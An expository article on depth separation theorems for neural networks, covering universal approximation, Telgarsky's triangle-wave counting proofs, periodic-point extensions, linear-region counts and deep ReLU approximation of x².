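# Depth separation in neural networks: why shallow networks fail on oscillating functions

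## What a depth separation says

A feedforward neural network computes a function in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Mathematicians have known since 1989 that a single hidden layer, if large enough, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. Practical networks still have many layers, which raises the question of what the extra layers add.

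A depth separation is a theorem that a small network of one depth can approximate some function, but a shallower network must be far larger, often exponentially larger, to do the same.

### Neurons, layers and depth

A neuron takes an input vector x with d coordinates and returns σ(⟨w, x⟩ + b). The weights w and the bias b are adjustable, ⟨w, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and σ is a nonlinear function called the activation. Most of the theorems concern the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, σ(z) = max(0, z). The expression inside the activation is an affine map of x, meaning a linear map plus a constant. Composing affine maps gives another affine map, so without σ, a hundred layers would be equivalent to one.

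A network with one hidden layer of m neurons computes

N(x) = Σᵢ vᵢ σ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ) + c,

with i running from 1 to m. With a second hidden layer of m neurons the formula becomes

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ σ( Σⱼ vᵢⱼ σ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩ + bⱼ) + aᵢ ) + c.

Depth is the number of hidden layers plus one, so the two formulas describe networks of depth 2 and depth 3. *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Eldan and Shamir, 2015) uses this convention. *Depth separation beyond radial functions* (Venturi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2021) counts only the hidden layers, so its depths are one lower for the same networks. Width is the largest number of neurons in any hidden layer.

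Each term of the depth-2 formula is a ridge function, meaning that it varies along the direction wᵢ and is constant in every direction perpendicular to it. A depth-2 network can only add ridge functions up, while a depth-3 network can also apply a nonlinear activation to the sums.

Adding a layer to a ReLU network never reduces the set of functions it can compute. A hidden layer's outputs are already zero or positive, so another ReLU layer can copy them unchanged. A depth-3 network of width m can therefore compute every function that a depth-2 network of width m can. The open question is how much is lost by removing a layer.

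### Universal approximation and the missing count

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that if an activation is continuous and tends to 0 on the far left and 1 on the far right, then for every continuous function f on the unit cube and every ε > 0, some depth-2 network with that activation stays within ε of f at every point of the cube. In the same year, Funahashi and the team of Hornik, Stinchcombe and White reached the same conclusion by different methods. Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, then showed that any bounded, nonconstant, continuous activation suffices.

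The ReLU is unbounded, but the difference max(0, z) − max(0, z − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and stays there, so a pair of ReLUs can replace one of Cybenko's neurons. In 1993 Leshno and colleagues proved that every continuous activation works except polynomials. A polynomial activation of degree p fails because a sum of any number of such neurons is still a polynomial of degree at most p. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026) notes that an earlier survey credits this theorem to Schwartz (1944).

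Cybenko's proof gives no neuron count because it argues by contradiction and never constructs a network. If depth-2 networks could not approximate some continuous function arbitrarily well, general theorems of functional analysis would supply a nonzero signed measure (a distribution of positive and negative mass over the cube) against which every neuron integrates to zero. As the neurons are made steeper, they approach indicators of half-spaces, so the measure must give zero mass to every half-space. Cybenko deduces that the measure's Fourier transform vanishes, which means the measure itself is zero, a contradiction. He states the result with no limit on the number of neurons or the size of the weights, and the *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) point out that the theorem also gives no way to find the weights.

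A network with a single hidden layer and a continuous activation cannot approximate all continuous functions of two or more inputs with a fixed number of neurons. *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity* (2026) restates this classical result.

The number of neurons sufficient to approximate a function f to within ε on the interval [0, 1] can be estimated from its Lipschitz constant L, the largest rate at which its output can change per unit of distance in its input. If the interval is divided into L/ε equal pieces, rounded up, a staircase that takes the value of f at the left end of each piece is never off by more than ε. Each step takes one neuron with a threshold activation, which jumps from 0 to 1. The analogous construction for d inputs needs two hidden layers. It divides the cube into cells of side δ and uses on the order of (1/δ)^d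 neurons. With 100 inputs and ten cells per side, there are 10^100 cells.

That figure comes from one crude construction, though, and does not prove that so many neurons are necessary. For some functions far fewer suffice. Barron showed in 1993 that one hidden layer of m + 1 neurons can approximate a function f on a ball of radius r with an average squared error of at most 4r²B²/m. Here B measures the high-frequency content of f. It is the sum, over the waves that make up f, of each wave's amplitude times its frequency. The dimension d does not appear explicitly in the bound, but B may grow exponentially with d. So a function that exponentially wide depth-2 networks cannot approximate on a ball of modest radius must have a very large B, which is one reason the known hard functions oscillate so much.

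To show that the neurons are really necessary one needs a lower bound, a proof that every smaller network fails.

### The formal statement

The function that a network has to compute or approximate is the target. A depth separation concerns a family of targets f₁, f₂, f₃, …, whose index n is usually the input dimension or the depth of the efficient network. With each target comes an input distribution Dₙ, a rule for drawing inputs at random, for example uniformly from the cube. The family separates a larger depth K from a smaller depth k if there is a constant c > 0 such that, for every sufficiently large n:

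- some network of depth K, with width at most polynomial in n, computes fₙ;
- every network N of depth k whose width is below a much larger bound W(n), typically exponential in n, has average squared error E(N(x) − fₙ(x))² ≥ c when x comes from Dₙ.

Many theorems use a slightly weaker upper bound. In the template from *Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (Safran, Eldan and Shamir, 2019), the deeper network must be able to reach any accuracy ε, but its width may grow polynomially in both d and 1/ε.

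An exponential depth separation has to be stated for a family of functions. For a single continuous function on a bounded region and a fixed ε, universal approximation guarantees that some finite width is enough at depth 2. That width is one fixed number, so "exponential" can only describe how the required width grows along a family.

To prove the upper bound, it is enough to find one deeper network that approximates the function well. The lower bound must hold for every setting of the shallower network's weights, however large, and some theorems prove it only when the weights are bounded. Vardi and Shamir (2020) point out in *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* that Daniely's 2017 separation of depth 3 from depth 2 assumes weights no larger than 2^d. Eldan and Shamir's result allows any real weights.

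The theorem also fixes the target and the distribution before the shallow network is chosen, so the network can be tailored to both. If the distribution were chosen last, it could put all the probability on the input where the given network does worst, and the lower bound would be much weaker.

The constant c must not shrink as n grows, and a separation with this property holds at constant accuracy. Venturi and colleagues distinguish two standards for approximation by shallow networks. A family is "universally approximable" at depth 2 if a width polynomial in d and 1/ε suffices. It is "fixed-threshold approximable" if, for each fixed ε, a width polynomial in d suffices, with an exponent that may depend on ε. Both definitions also limit the size of the weights. Some families meet the weaker standard but fail the stronger one because the exponent grows without bound as ε shrinks. A superpolynomial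 lower bound at constant accuracy rules out both kinds of approximation.

The definition does not require the hard targets to be common or useful. One family of hard functions is enough to refute the claim that a small network of depth k can approximate anything a small network of depth K can compute. The result is therefore worst-case in the choice of function, even though it averages the error over inputs. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, acknowledges that the main theorem there provides only one hard network for each k. Whether recognising faces or predicting text resembles such a function is a separate question, as is whether training can find a network that computes it. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021), in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, stress that a network's ability to express a target does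 not give an efficient algorithm for learning it.

### Which error?

The strictest demand is exact computation, N(x) = f(x) at every point of the domain. Cybenko thought that this was "asking for too much" of a finite sum of neurons, but it is a sensible demand for ReLU networks when the target is itself piecewise linear. The sup-norm error is the largest value of |N(x) − f(x)| over the domain. L1 error is the average of |N(x) − f(x)| under the input distribution, and L2 error is the average of its square. (Some papers, Vardi and Shamir's among them, take the square root for the L2 norm.)

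A network that approximates a function well in a strict sense also does so in the looser ones. If a network computes the function exactly, its sup-norm error is zero. If the sup-norm error is at most ε, the L2 error is at most ε² under every distribution on the domain. If the L2 error is at most ε², the L1 error is at most ε, because the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares.

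Unlike upper bounds, lower bounds carry over from L1 error to L2 and sup-norm error. Telgarsky's theorem shows that small shallow networks have L1 error of at least 1/64 on its target function. Their squared L2 error is therefore at least 1/4096, their sup-norm error is at least 1/64, and they cannot compute the function exactly.

A small L2 error does not guarantee a small sup-norm error. A network that is wrong by 1 on a millionth of the inputs and exact elsewhere has a squared L2 error of 0.000001 but a sup-norm error of 1. Nor does a small L1 error guarantee a small L2 error. A network that is wrong by 1000 on one input in 100,000 and exact elsewhere has an L1 error of 0.01 but a squared L2 error of 10.

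The gap between exact and approximate computation is even wider. The function max(0, x, y) is linear in each of three regions of the plane, and the creases between these regions are three rays that meet at the origin. In a depth-2 ReLU network, every crease runs along an entire straight line, because the change of slope across a neuron's boundary is the same all the way along it. The creases therefore can't stop at the origin, so no depth-2 network of any width can compute this function exactly. A depth-3 network can do so with a handful of neurons by taking one pairwise maximum and then another. But by universal approximation, depth-2 networks can get as close as desired to the function on any bounded region. Safran (2026) warns in *Every Layer Counts* that an exact-computation lower bound in that paper does not by itself imply that approximation is hard.

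### The constant predictor as a baseline

Whether an error of 0.01 is large depends on the error a trivial network can achieve. Setting every vᵢ to zero in the depth-2 formula leaves the constant c, which has the smallest L2 error when it equals the target's mean. That error is the target's variance, so no lower bound on the error of shallow networks can exceed it. A good lower bound is a sizeable fraction of the variance.

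Without this comparison, errors are easy to manipulate. Multiplying a target by 10 multiplies its mean squared (L2) errors by 100, which is why Venturi and colleagues normalise their targets to size at most 1. Even a normalised target can be complicated but easy to approximate. A function that equals 1 on a 2^−d fraction of the inputs and 0 elsewhere may be very complicated, but the constant 0 approximates it with error 2^−d, so it cannot separate deep networks from shallow ones at constant accuracy.

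Safran's 2026 theorem passes the test comfortably. The target's values are spread evenly over [0, 1], so the best constant approximation has an error equal to their variance, 1/12. The theorem proves that a narrow shallow network has an error of at least 1/24, so it can remove at most half of the constant's error.

A stronger separation requires that shallow networks fail even to weakly approximate the targets, meaning that they barely improve on a constant predictor. Malach and colleagues define weak approximation for labels of +1 and −1 using the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·N(x)) for a label y, under which the predictor that always outputs 0 has loss exactly 1. A class of networks weakly approximates a family of targets if it brings the loss down to 1 − 1/p(n) for some polynomial p.

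### Three kinds of separation

In one kind of depth separation, the efficient network gets deeper across the family of target functions, while the networks it is compared with stay much shallower. Telgarsky's target functions depend on only one input and can be computed by networks with on the order of k³ layers of constant width. Networks with at most about k layers need on the order of 2^k neurons to approximate them.

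A separation between depth 3 and depth 2 keeps both depths fixed while the input dimension d grows. Eldan and Shamir gave the first exponential separation of this kind for standard networks with unrestricted weights. Their target function depends almost entirely on the length of the input vector.

**Adjacent fixed depths.** The goal here is to separate depth k + 1 from depth k for every k ≥ 2. For a decade, nobody had an exponential separation between any two fixed depths when the shallower was at least 3. In 2026, Safran proved one for all adjacent pairs, under input distributions that lie exponentially far from the origin.

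## Triangle waves and the counting argument

Telgarsky's separation, in which the efficient network keeps getting deeper, is the easiest to prove in full. The proof uses a single input variable, a zigzag function and a way of counting the straight segments in a function's graph.

### Folding the interval

The building block is the tent map on [0, 1]:

m(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2).

The second neuron outputs zero up to x = 1/2, so m(x) = 2x there. Past 1/2 it subtracts 4x − 2, which leaves m(x) = 2 − 2x. Two neurons therefore produce a function that rises linearly from 0 to 1 and then falls linearly back to 0.

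Now apply the map to its own output. While x goes from 0 to 1/2, m(x) covers the whole interval from 0 to 1, so m(m(x)) draws a complete tent in half the space. While x goes from 1/2 to 1, m(x) travels back from 1 to 0, and m(m(x)) draws a second tent. A third application doubles the number again:

| x | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 5/8 | 3/4 | 7/8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m(x) | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
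| m(m(x)) | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| m(m(m(x))) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The n-fold composition of m, written m^n, is a triangle wave with 2^(n−1) identical teeth side by side, each rising from 0 to 1 and falling back to 0. The proof is by induction. For n = 1 there is one tooth. If the statement holds for n, then on the left half of the interval m^(n+1)(x) = m^n(2x), which is the wave m^n compressed to half its width. On the right half, m^(n+1)(x) = m^n(2 − 2x), which is the mirror image of that compressed wave. Because the wave is symmetric, its mirror image has the same shape, so the number of teeth doubles. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, called m the mirror map because of this reflection.

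Each application of m adds one hidden layer of two neurons, because the weighted sum that ends one tent merges with the weighted sum that begins the next. The network for m^n therefore has 2n neurons at depth n + 1, with no weight larger than 4 in absolute value. Although the weights are small, every tooth rises and falls at a rate of 2^n.

### Counting pieces

A ReLU network with one input computes a continuous function whose graph consists of straight segments. A linear piece is a maximal interval on which the function is affine. Two facts in Telgarsky's 2015 note imply an upper bound on the number of pieces a network can have.

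- If f has a pieces and g has b pieces, then f + g has at most a + b, because the sum can bend only where f or g bends.
- The composition f(g(x)) has at most ab pieces. Along any one piece of g, the value g(x) moves steadily in one direction or stays put, so it passes through each piece of f at most once.

So the number of pieces can grow additively when functions are summed and multiplicatively when they are composed. In a network of width w, a neuron in the first hidden layer has at most 2 pieces. A neuron in the second layer sums w of those, for at most 2w pieces, and its ReLU can at most double that to 4w. Each further layer multiplies the bound by 2w. The output sums the w neurons of the last hidden layer, so a network of depth k, which has k − 1 hidden layers, has at most (2w)^(k−1) pieces, a bound that grows polynomially with width but exponentially with depth.

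This count is slightly too high. With one hidden layer, w neurons bend the graph at most w times, so it has at most w + 1 pieces, not 2w. In each later layer, a neuron receives a straight line between neighbouring bends of the previous layer, and can add at most one bend there. Each hidden layer therefore multiplies the number of pieces by at most w + 1, and the total is at most (w + 1)^(k−1).

### From pieces to squared error

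Let x be uniform on [0, 1], and let N be any function with p linear pieces. N bends p − 1 times, and each bend lies inside at most one tooth of the wave m^n. So at least 2^(n−1) − (p − 1) teeth contain no bend, and N is a straight line over each of them.

A straight line is a hopeless fit to a tooth. Let the tooth have centre c and width h, and write the line as a + b(x − c). The tooth's values are spread evenly over [0, 1], so they have mean 1/2 and variance 1/12. The tooth is also symmetric about c, so it has no correlation with the sloping term b(x − c). The average squared error over the tooth is then

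1/12 + (a − 1/2)² + b²h²/12,

which is smallest for the flat line at height 1/2. No choice of a and b gets it below 1/12. Adding up the teeth without bends gives

E(N(x) − m^n(x))² ≥ (1/12) · (1 − (p − 1)/2^(n−1)).

The best constant predictor has an error of 1/12 on the whole wave. A function with p pieces can therefore reduce this error by at most a fraction (p − 1)/2^(n−1). To halve the error, the function needs more than half as many bends as the wave has teeth.

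### Twenty applications

Take n = 20. The wave has 524,288 teeth, and the deep network computes it exactly with 40 neurons at depth 21. A shallower network with an error below 1/24 must bend more than 262,144 times, so it needs at least 262,146 pieces. The two piece counts turn this into a minimum width:

| Depth | Minimum width from (2w)^(k−1) | Minimum width from (w + 1)^(k−1) | Width that computes the wave exactly |
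|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 131,073 | 262,145 | 1,048,576 |
| 3 | 257 | 512 | 1,024 |
| 5 | 12 | 22 | 32 |

A depth-2 network needs about 262,000 neurons, while the deep network uses 40. At depth 3, the minimum width falls to 257 neurons by the simple count, or 512 by the careful one. At depth 5, the simple count rules out only networks narrower than 12 neurons.

The last column shows that most of this collapse is not an artefact of a weak proof. *Sharp Representation Theorems for ReLU Networks with Precise Dependence on Depth* gives the relevant construction, in which a single wide layer produces many teeth at once and composing two triangle waves multiplies their frequencies. Since m^20 is m^10 applied twice, and m^10 has 1,024 pieces, two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons compute the wave exactly. Four hidden layers of 32 neurons also compute it exactly, because m^20 is m^5 applied four times.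 These four layers have 128 neurons in total, about three times as many as the deep network.

In general, a network of depth k needs a width of roughly 2^(n/(k−1)) for the wave. This is exponential in n for every fixed k, but so is the width of roughly 2^(n/k) needed at depth k + 1. Removing one layer therefore roughly raises the required width to the power k/(k−1). For example, going from depth 3 to depth 2 roughly squares it.

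No function of one input gives an exponential gap between two fixed depths. A network of fixed depth K and width w computes a function with at most (w + 1)^(K−1) linear pieces on [0, 1]. A depth-2 network can reproduce that function exactly with one neuron per piece, using one for the initial slope and one for each bend, so its width is polynomial in w. With one input, the gap can be exponential only if the deeper network's depth grows along the family. An exponential separation of depth 3 from depth 2 therefore needs many input dimensions and an argument other than counting pieces along a line.

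### Telgarsky's two theorems

Telgarsky's 2015 theorem is about classification, where a network labels a point 1 if its output is at least 1/2, and 0 otherwise. Let k, l and w be positive integers with w ≤ 2^((k−3)/l − 1). Then there are 2^k labelled points in [0, 1] that some ReLU network with 2k layers of two neurons each labels correctly, while every ReLU network with l layers and at most w neurons per layer mislabels at least a sixth of them. Telgarsky counts the output node as a layer, so these layer counts are depths.

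The points are i/2^k for i = 0, 1, 2, …, with labels that alternate between 0 and 1, and the wave m^k passes through all of them. A function with t pieces crosses the height 1/2 at most 2t − 1 times, so the label it predicts is constant on each of at most 2t intervals. At least 2^k − 4t points lie in intervals that contain three or more points, and in each such interval the predicted label is wrong for at least a third of the points. Substituting t = (2w)^l gives the bound of one sixth.

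The theorem's bounds are much looser than those from the direct count. For k = 20 and two layers, it rules out widths only up to about 181, because it treats the single output node as another full layer.

The error measure also has a weakness. Chatziafratis, Nagarajan and Panageas (2020) point out in *Better Depth-Width Trade-offs for Neural Networks through the lens of Dynamical Systems* that two functions can agree almost everywhere and still have a large classification error if they differ at the chosen points. Telgarsky's 2016 theorem avoids this weakness by averaging the error over the whole cube.

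For every k ≥ 1 and every input dimension d ≥ 1, Telgarsky constructs a function with these two properties:

- a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers, 3k³ + 12 neurons and 4 + d distinct parameters computes it;
- every ReLU network with at most k layers and at most 2^k neurons in total has an L1 error of at least 1/64 on the unit cube [0, 1]^d.

The function is a triangle wave that applies the tent map k³ + 4 times to the first coordinate and ignores the others. This version puts an extra ReLU around each tent to keep it at zero outside [0, 1], so each tent takes two layers and three neurons. Fixing the other coordinates turns the shallow network into a network with one input and no more neurons than before. The one-dimensional bound therefore holds on every line parallel to the first axis, and averaging over these lines gives the bound on the cube.

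The proof counts crossings instead of pieces. The crossing number Cr(f) is the number of intervals into which the line splits when one marks where f is at least 1/2 and where it is below. Telgarsky's lemma compares two functions f and g. Among the intervals of f, the fraction on which g is on the wrong side of 1/2 throughout is at least

(1/2) · (1 − 2 Cr(g)/Cr(f)).

Within any interval where g stays on one side of 1/2, the intervals of f alternate between the two sides, so g is wrong on about half of them. This count excludes the intervals of f that straddle a boundary between intervals of g, and there are fewer than Cr(g) of those.

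In the theorem, the wave has a crossing number of 2^(k³+4) + 1, and the shallow network has one of at most 2^(k³+2). By the lemma, the network and the wave are on opposite sides of 1/2 on at least a quarter of the wave's intervals. On those intervals, the network is at least as far from the wave as 1/2 is. Because the wave's triangles are equally tall and evenly spaced, the areas between the wave and 1/2 add up to 1/64.

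### Other gates and decision trees

The counting argument applies to many gates besides ReLUs. Telgarsky states the theorem for semi-algebraic gates, which apply one polynomial in each region of their input space, where the regions are defined by polynomial inequalities. Three numbers describe such a gate: t, the number of polynomials in the inequalities; α, their largest degree; and β, the largest degree of the polynomials that the gate outputs. A ReLU neuron has t = α = β = 1. Gates that return the maximum of their inputs and the product nodes of sum-product networks are also semi-algebraic. For networks of semi-algebraic gates with at most k layers, the limit of 2^k neurons becomes 2^k/(tαβ).

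These gates are the reason for the k³ in the theorem. Composing polynomials multiplies their degrees, and a polynomial of high degree can cross 1/2 many times, so the target needs extra teeth to outnumber those crossings. For ReLU networks alone, k² + 1 applications are enough. A network of depth k and width at most 2^k has at most (2^(k+1))^(k−1) = 2^(k²−1) pieces. The wave has 2^(k²) teeth, so the L2 bound gives an error above 1/24.

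Boosted decision trees do even worse on the wave. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, each comparing a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold, and returns a constant. Boosting takes a weighted sum of many trees and never composes them. Along a line, each tree is a step function with no more steps than the tree has nodes, and the sum has at most the total number of steps. Telgarsky's theorem gives the same lower bound of 1/64 on the L1 error for any weighted sum of t trees with at most 2^(k³)/t nodes each. To get below that error, boosted trees need more than 2^(k³) nodes in total, while the deep network needs about 3k³.

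### How special the wave is

It would be easy to conclude that deep networks can compute wildly complicated functions in general. Telgarsky's companion theorem shows that they can't. It fixes a network's wiring, with at most p adjustable parameters, l layers and M gates, and gives n points labels by independent coin flips. If

n ≥ 8pl² ln(8eMtαβp(l + 1)) + 4 ln(1/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting of the parameters mislabels at least a quarter of the points.

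The deep network for the wave has on the order of k³ layers and k³ parameters, so about k⁹ points, up to a logarithmic factor, are enough to make most random labellings impossible to match with the same wiring. For k = 10, the network can match alternating labels on more than 2^1000 points, but for most random labellings of a few trillion points, no network with that wiring can match the labels.

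This follows from another counting argument. As its parameters vary, the network can produce only a limited number of the 2^n possible labellings of n points. Once n is well above pl², that number is a negligible fraction of 2^n.

Depth therefore adds complexity through repetition, since every tooth of the wave is a copy of the same tent. Telgarsky notes that this generalizes. If a function g on [0, 1] is symmetric about 1/2, applying g to the output of m^k produces 2^k copies of g side by side. A deep network can make these copies with few units because it computes g only once. Folding the input in this way does not help if the target has no such repetition.

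### Which maps oscillate when iterated

The choice of the tent map matters, and Telgarsky (2016) ends by asking for a description of many hard functions instead of one. In *Depth-Width Trade-offs for ReLU Networks via Sharkovsky's Theorem*, Chatziafratis, Panageas and colleagues (2019) compare the tent map with a tent of slope 1, which the same network computes when its output weights are halved. This second tent peaks at 1/2 and leaves every value between 0 and 1/2 unchanged, so applying it again has no effect.

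Their explanation uses periodic points. A point has period q under a map f if it first returns to its starting position after q applications of f. The tent map of slope 2 sends 2/9 to 4/9, then to 8/9, then back to 2/9, so 2/9 has period 3.

That single cycle forces the number of oscillations to grow exponentially. Let A be the interval from 2/9 to 4/9 and B the interval from 4/9 to 8/9. The map stretches A over all of B, and it stretches B over both A and B. A function crosses an interval each time its graph runs from one end value to the other. Each time m^n crosses A, m^(n+1) crosses B, and each time m^n crosses B, m^(n+1) crosses both. The numbers of crossings of B are therefore at least 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, the Fibonacci numbers, which grow like 1.618^n. Any continuous map of an interval to itself with a point of period 3 has at least this growth. The tent map's crossings grow faster,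 like 2^n.

Chatziafratis and colleagues extend the argument to every period that is not a power of two. They use a theorem Sharkovsky proved in the 1960s, which orders the whole numbers in a list that begins 3, 5, 7 and ends 8, 4, 2, 1. A continuous map with one period also has every period later in the list. If some period is not a power of two, the number of crossings grows exponentially under iteration, and shallow networks of less than exponential width have a classification error of at least 1/4 on suitably chosen points. If all periods are powers of two, the growth can be very slow. The map 1 − x has period 2, and its iterates alternate between 1 − x and x. In another of their examples, which has period 4, the number of crossings grows only linearly.

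An L1 bound depends on the area each oscillation encloses as well as the number of crossings. Chatziafratis and colleagues derived such a bound in the 2020 paper by comparing two growth rates. Suppose the number of crossings of f^n between two heights y and z grows like ρ^n, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of f. Then f^n has a Lipschitz constant of at most L^n, so each oscillation encloses an area of at least a constant times 1/L^n. With about ρ^n oscillations, the total area is of order (ρ/L)^n. L can never be smaller than ρ, because f^n must cover the distance between y and z about ρ^n times within a fixed interval. If L equals ρ, as in the tent map where both are 2, the total does not shrink, and shallow networks have an L1 error of at least (z − y)²/32. If L is larger than ρ, the lower bound tends to zero as n grows.

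A function can have exponentially many oscillations and still be easy for a shallow network to approximate, if the oscillations are small. *Expressivity of Neural Networks via Chaotic Itineraries beyond Sharkovsky's Theorem* (Sanford and Chatziafratis, 2021) constructs a single-peaked map with a point of period 3, so its iterates have exponentially many oscillations, but each oscillation is at most ε high, where ε can be arbitrarily small. A depth-2 network of constant width approximates all the iterates to within ε.

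Their remedy is to require the map to be symmetric and concave with a single peak, and to consider the order in which it visits the points of a cycle. If it visits them from left to right before returning to the leftmost, the iterated map crosses some height interval of length at least 1/18 exponentially many times. The sup-norm error of shallow networks then stays above a fixed constant. The growth rate of the crossings is 1.618 for such a cycle of three points, 1.839 for four and 1.999 for ten, approaching the tent map's rate of 2.

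The order in which a map visits the points of a cycle can matter more than the cycle's period. Suppose a map has a cycle of four points, numbered from left to right. If it visits them in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the number of oscillations in its n-th iterate grows like 1.839^n. If it visits them in the order 1, 3, 2, 4 and has no cycle of eight points, a depth-2 network of width on the order of n³/ε approximates the n-th iterate to within ε everywhere. Two maps with the same period and similar graphs can therefore differ in whether their iterates are hard or easy for shallow networks to approximate.

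### Regions with many inputs

With several inputs, the linear pieces become regions, which researchers were already counting before the triangle-wave argument appeared. One hidden layer of w ReLU neurons divides a d-dimensional input space along w hyperplanes. By a classical formula of Zaslavsky, w hyperplanes form at most C(w, 0) + C(w, 1) + … + C(w, d) regions, where C(w, j) is the number of ways to choose j of them. For d = 1, this bound is the familiar w + 1.

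*On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) showed that deep networks can have many more regions than shallow ones with the same number of neurons, but only asymptotically. In *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) improved the count so that it favours deep networks even when they have only a moderate number of layers.

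Their construction folds space the way the tent map folds an interval. Taking the absolute value of both coordinates, for example, lays the four quadrants of the plane on top of one another, and whatever the later layers draw on the folded sheet appears in all four. A layer of w neurons can divide them into d groups and use each group to zigzag one coordinate, which stacks ⌊w/d⌋^d cells into one. The last hidden layer then cuts up the stack. With L hidden layers of width w ≥ d, the maximum number of regions is at least

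⌊w/d⌋^(d(L−1)) · (C(w, 0) + C(w, 1) + … + C(w, d)).

With two inputs, a network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons each can have at least 2,110,000 regions, while a network with a single hidden layer of 60 neurons can have at most 1,831.

Berzal (2026), in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*, concludes from this formula that deep networks are exponentially more expressive than shallow ones with the same number of parameters. That is correct if expressive means having many regions, but it does not show that shallow networks approximate any function badly. The formula concerns the best choice of weights, and it does not identify a target function that shallow networks fail to approximate within a given error. It also counts a slight change in slope the same as a sharp one. A triangle wave scaled down to a height of 0.001 keeps all its pieces, yet a constant at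 half that height is within 0.0005 of it everywhere.

Proving an error bound requires an upper limit on the number of regions in the approximating network, and a target whose oscillations are large and cover a fixed fraction of the inputs. The triangle wave's oscillations have both properties, so a short proof works for it.

The high counts are also not typical. Montúfar and colleagues point out that a small enough change to the construction's weights destroys none of the regions, but they allow that the chance of landing near those weights may be very small. According to work reviewed in *How Many Neurons Does it Take to Approximate the Maximum?* (2023), the expected number of regions at random initialisation is only linear in the size of the network.

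Counting arguments can also fail to rule out approximation when the inputs are bits. Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, construct functions of n bits that a ReLU network of depth n + 1 and constant width computes exactly. Any network of depth k and width w that computes them exactly must have w^k at least proportional to 2^n, much the same trade-off as for the triangle wave. But this lower bound relies on exact computation. A threshold circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can compute the output truncated to exponential precision.

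## Smooth functions approximated to high accuracy

The triangle wave is hard for shallow networks because it oscillates. Depth can also help with a function as simple as x², which only rises from 0 to 1 on the unit interval, if the allowed error is small enough. Three independent papers proved versions of this in October 2016.

### Fitting a parabola with straight lines

Let x be uniform on [0, 1], and let N be any function with p linear pieces. On a piece with centre c and width h, write x = c + t, so that x² = c² + 2ct + t². A straight line can match c² + 2ct exactly, which leaves t². As on a tooth of the triangle wave, symmetry rules out any gain from tilting the line further, so the best fit to t² is its mean, h²/12. The average squared error over the piece is then the variance of t²:

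h⁴/80 − h⁴/144 = h⁴/180.

The centre c has dropped out, because a parabola has the same curvature everywhere. The piece makes up a fraction h of the interval, so it adds h⁵/180 to the total. The widths sum to 1, and the sum of their fifth powers is smallest when they are all equal. Therefore

E(N(x) − x²)² ≥ 1/(180p⁴).

*Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2016) proves this bound with Legendre polynomials. The bound is exact because the best linear approximations on p equal pieces join at the endpoints, and a depth-2 network with p neurons computes the resulting function.

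A network of depth k and width w has at most (w + 1)^(k−1) pieces. For an L2 error of ε², which corresponds to a typical error of ε in the output, it needs

(w + 1)^(k−1) ≥ 0.27/√ε.

At any fixed depth k, the width must therefore grow at least as fast as ε^(−1/(2(k−1))), a power of 1/ε. At depth 2, making the error 100 times smaller raises this lower bound on the number of neurons tenfold.

### Squaring with triangle waves

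A deep network can produce the pieces much faster. *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2016) builds x² by starting with the line x and using the triangle waves m^s.

Between two neighbouring points a and a + h, the chord of the parabola lies above it by (x − a)(a + h − x). This excess is largest at the midpoint, where it equals h²/4. To improve the fit, add the midpoint as a new corner. The chord has to come down by h²/4 there and stay put at both ends, so the correction is a tent of height h²/4. Every interval needs a tent of the same height, again because the curvature is constant, and a row of identical tents is a triangle wave. After s − 1 rounds of halving, h = 2^−(s−1), so the next correction is m^s(x)/4^s. After n rounds the approximation is

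fₙ(x) = x − m(x)/4 − m²(x)/16 − … − mⁿ(x)/4ⁿ.

The approximation with n waves equals x² at all multiples of 2^−n, and between them it is too high by at most 4^−(n+1). For example, at x = 3/8 the first three waves have the values 3/4, 1/2 and 1. The approximation goes from 0.375 to 0.1875, then 0.15625, then 0.140625, which is exactly (3/8)². It stays there because all later waves are zero at x = 3/8.

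Each new wave requires one more layer. The 2024 textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* uses two neurons per layer to compute the next wave and a third to carry the running total. This total is never negative, so a ReLU passes it on unchanged. The first layer can share a neuron, so a network of depth n + 1 has 3n − 1 neurons. Each added layer doubles the number of pieces and divides the largest error by four.

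Nine waves are enough to keep the error below one millionth at every point of the interval. They bring it below 4^−10, about 0.00000095, using 26 neurons at depth 10. A depth-2 network needs at least 273 neurons to meet the weaker requirement of an L2 error of 10^−12. The deep network is therefore smaller, but not dramatically so, and at depth 3 the piece count rules out only widths below 16. For an error of 10^−12, the deep network grows to 56 neurons, while the minimum at depth 2 rises to about 273,000 neurons and the minimum width at depth 3 rises to 522.

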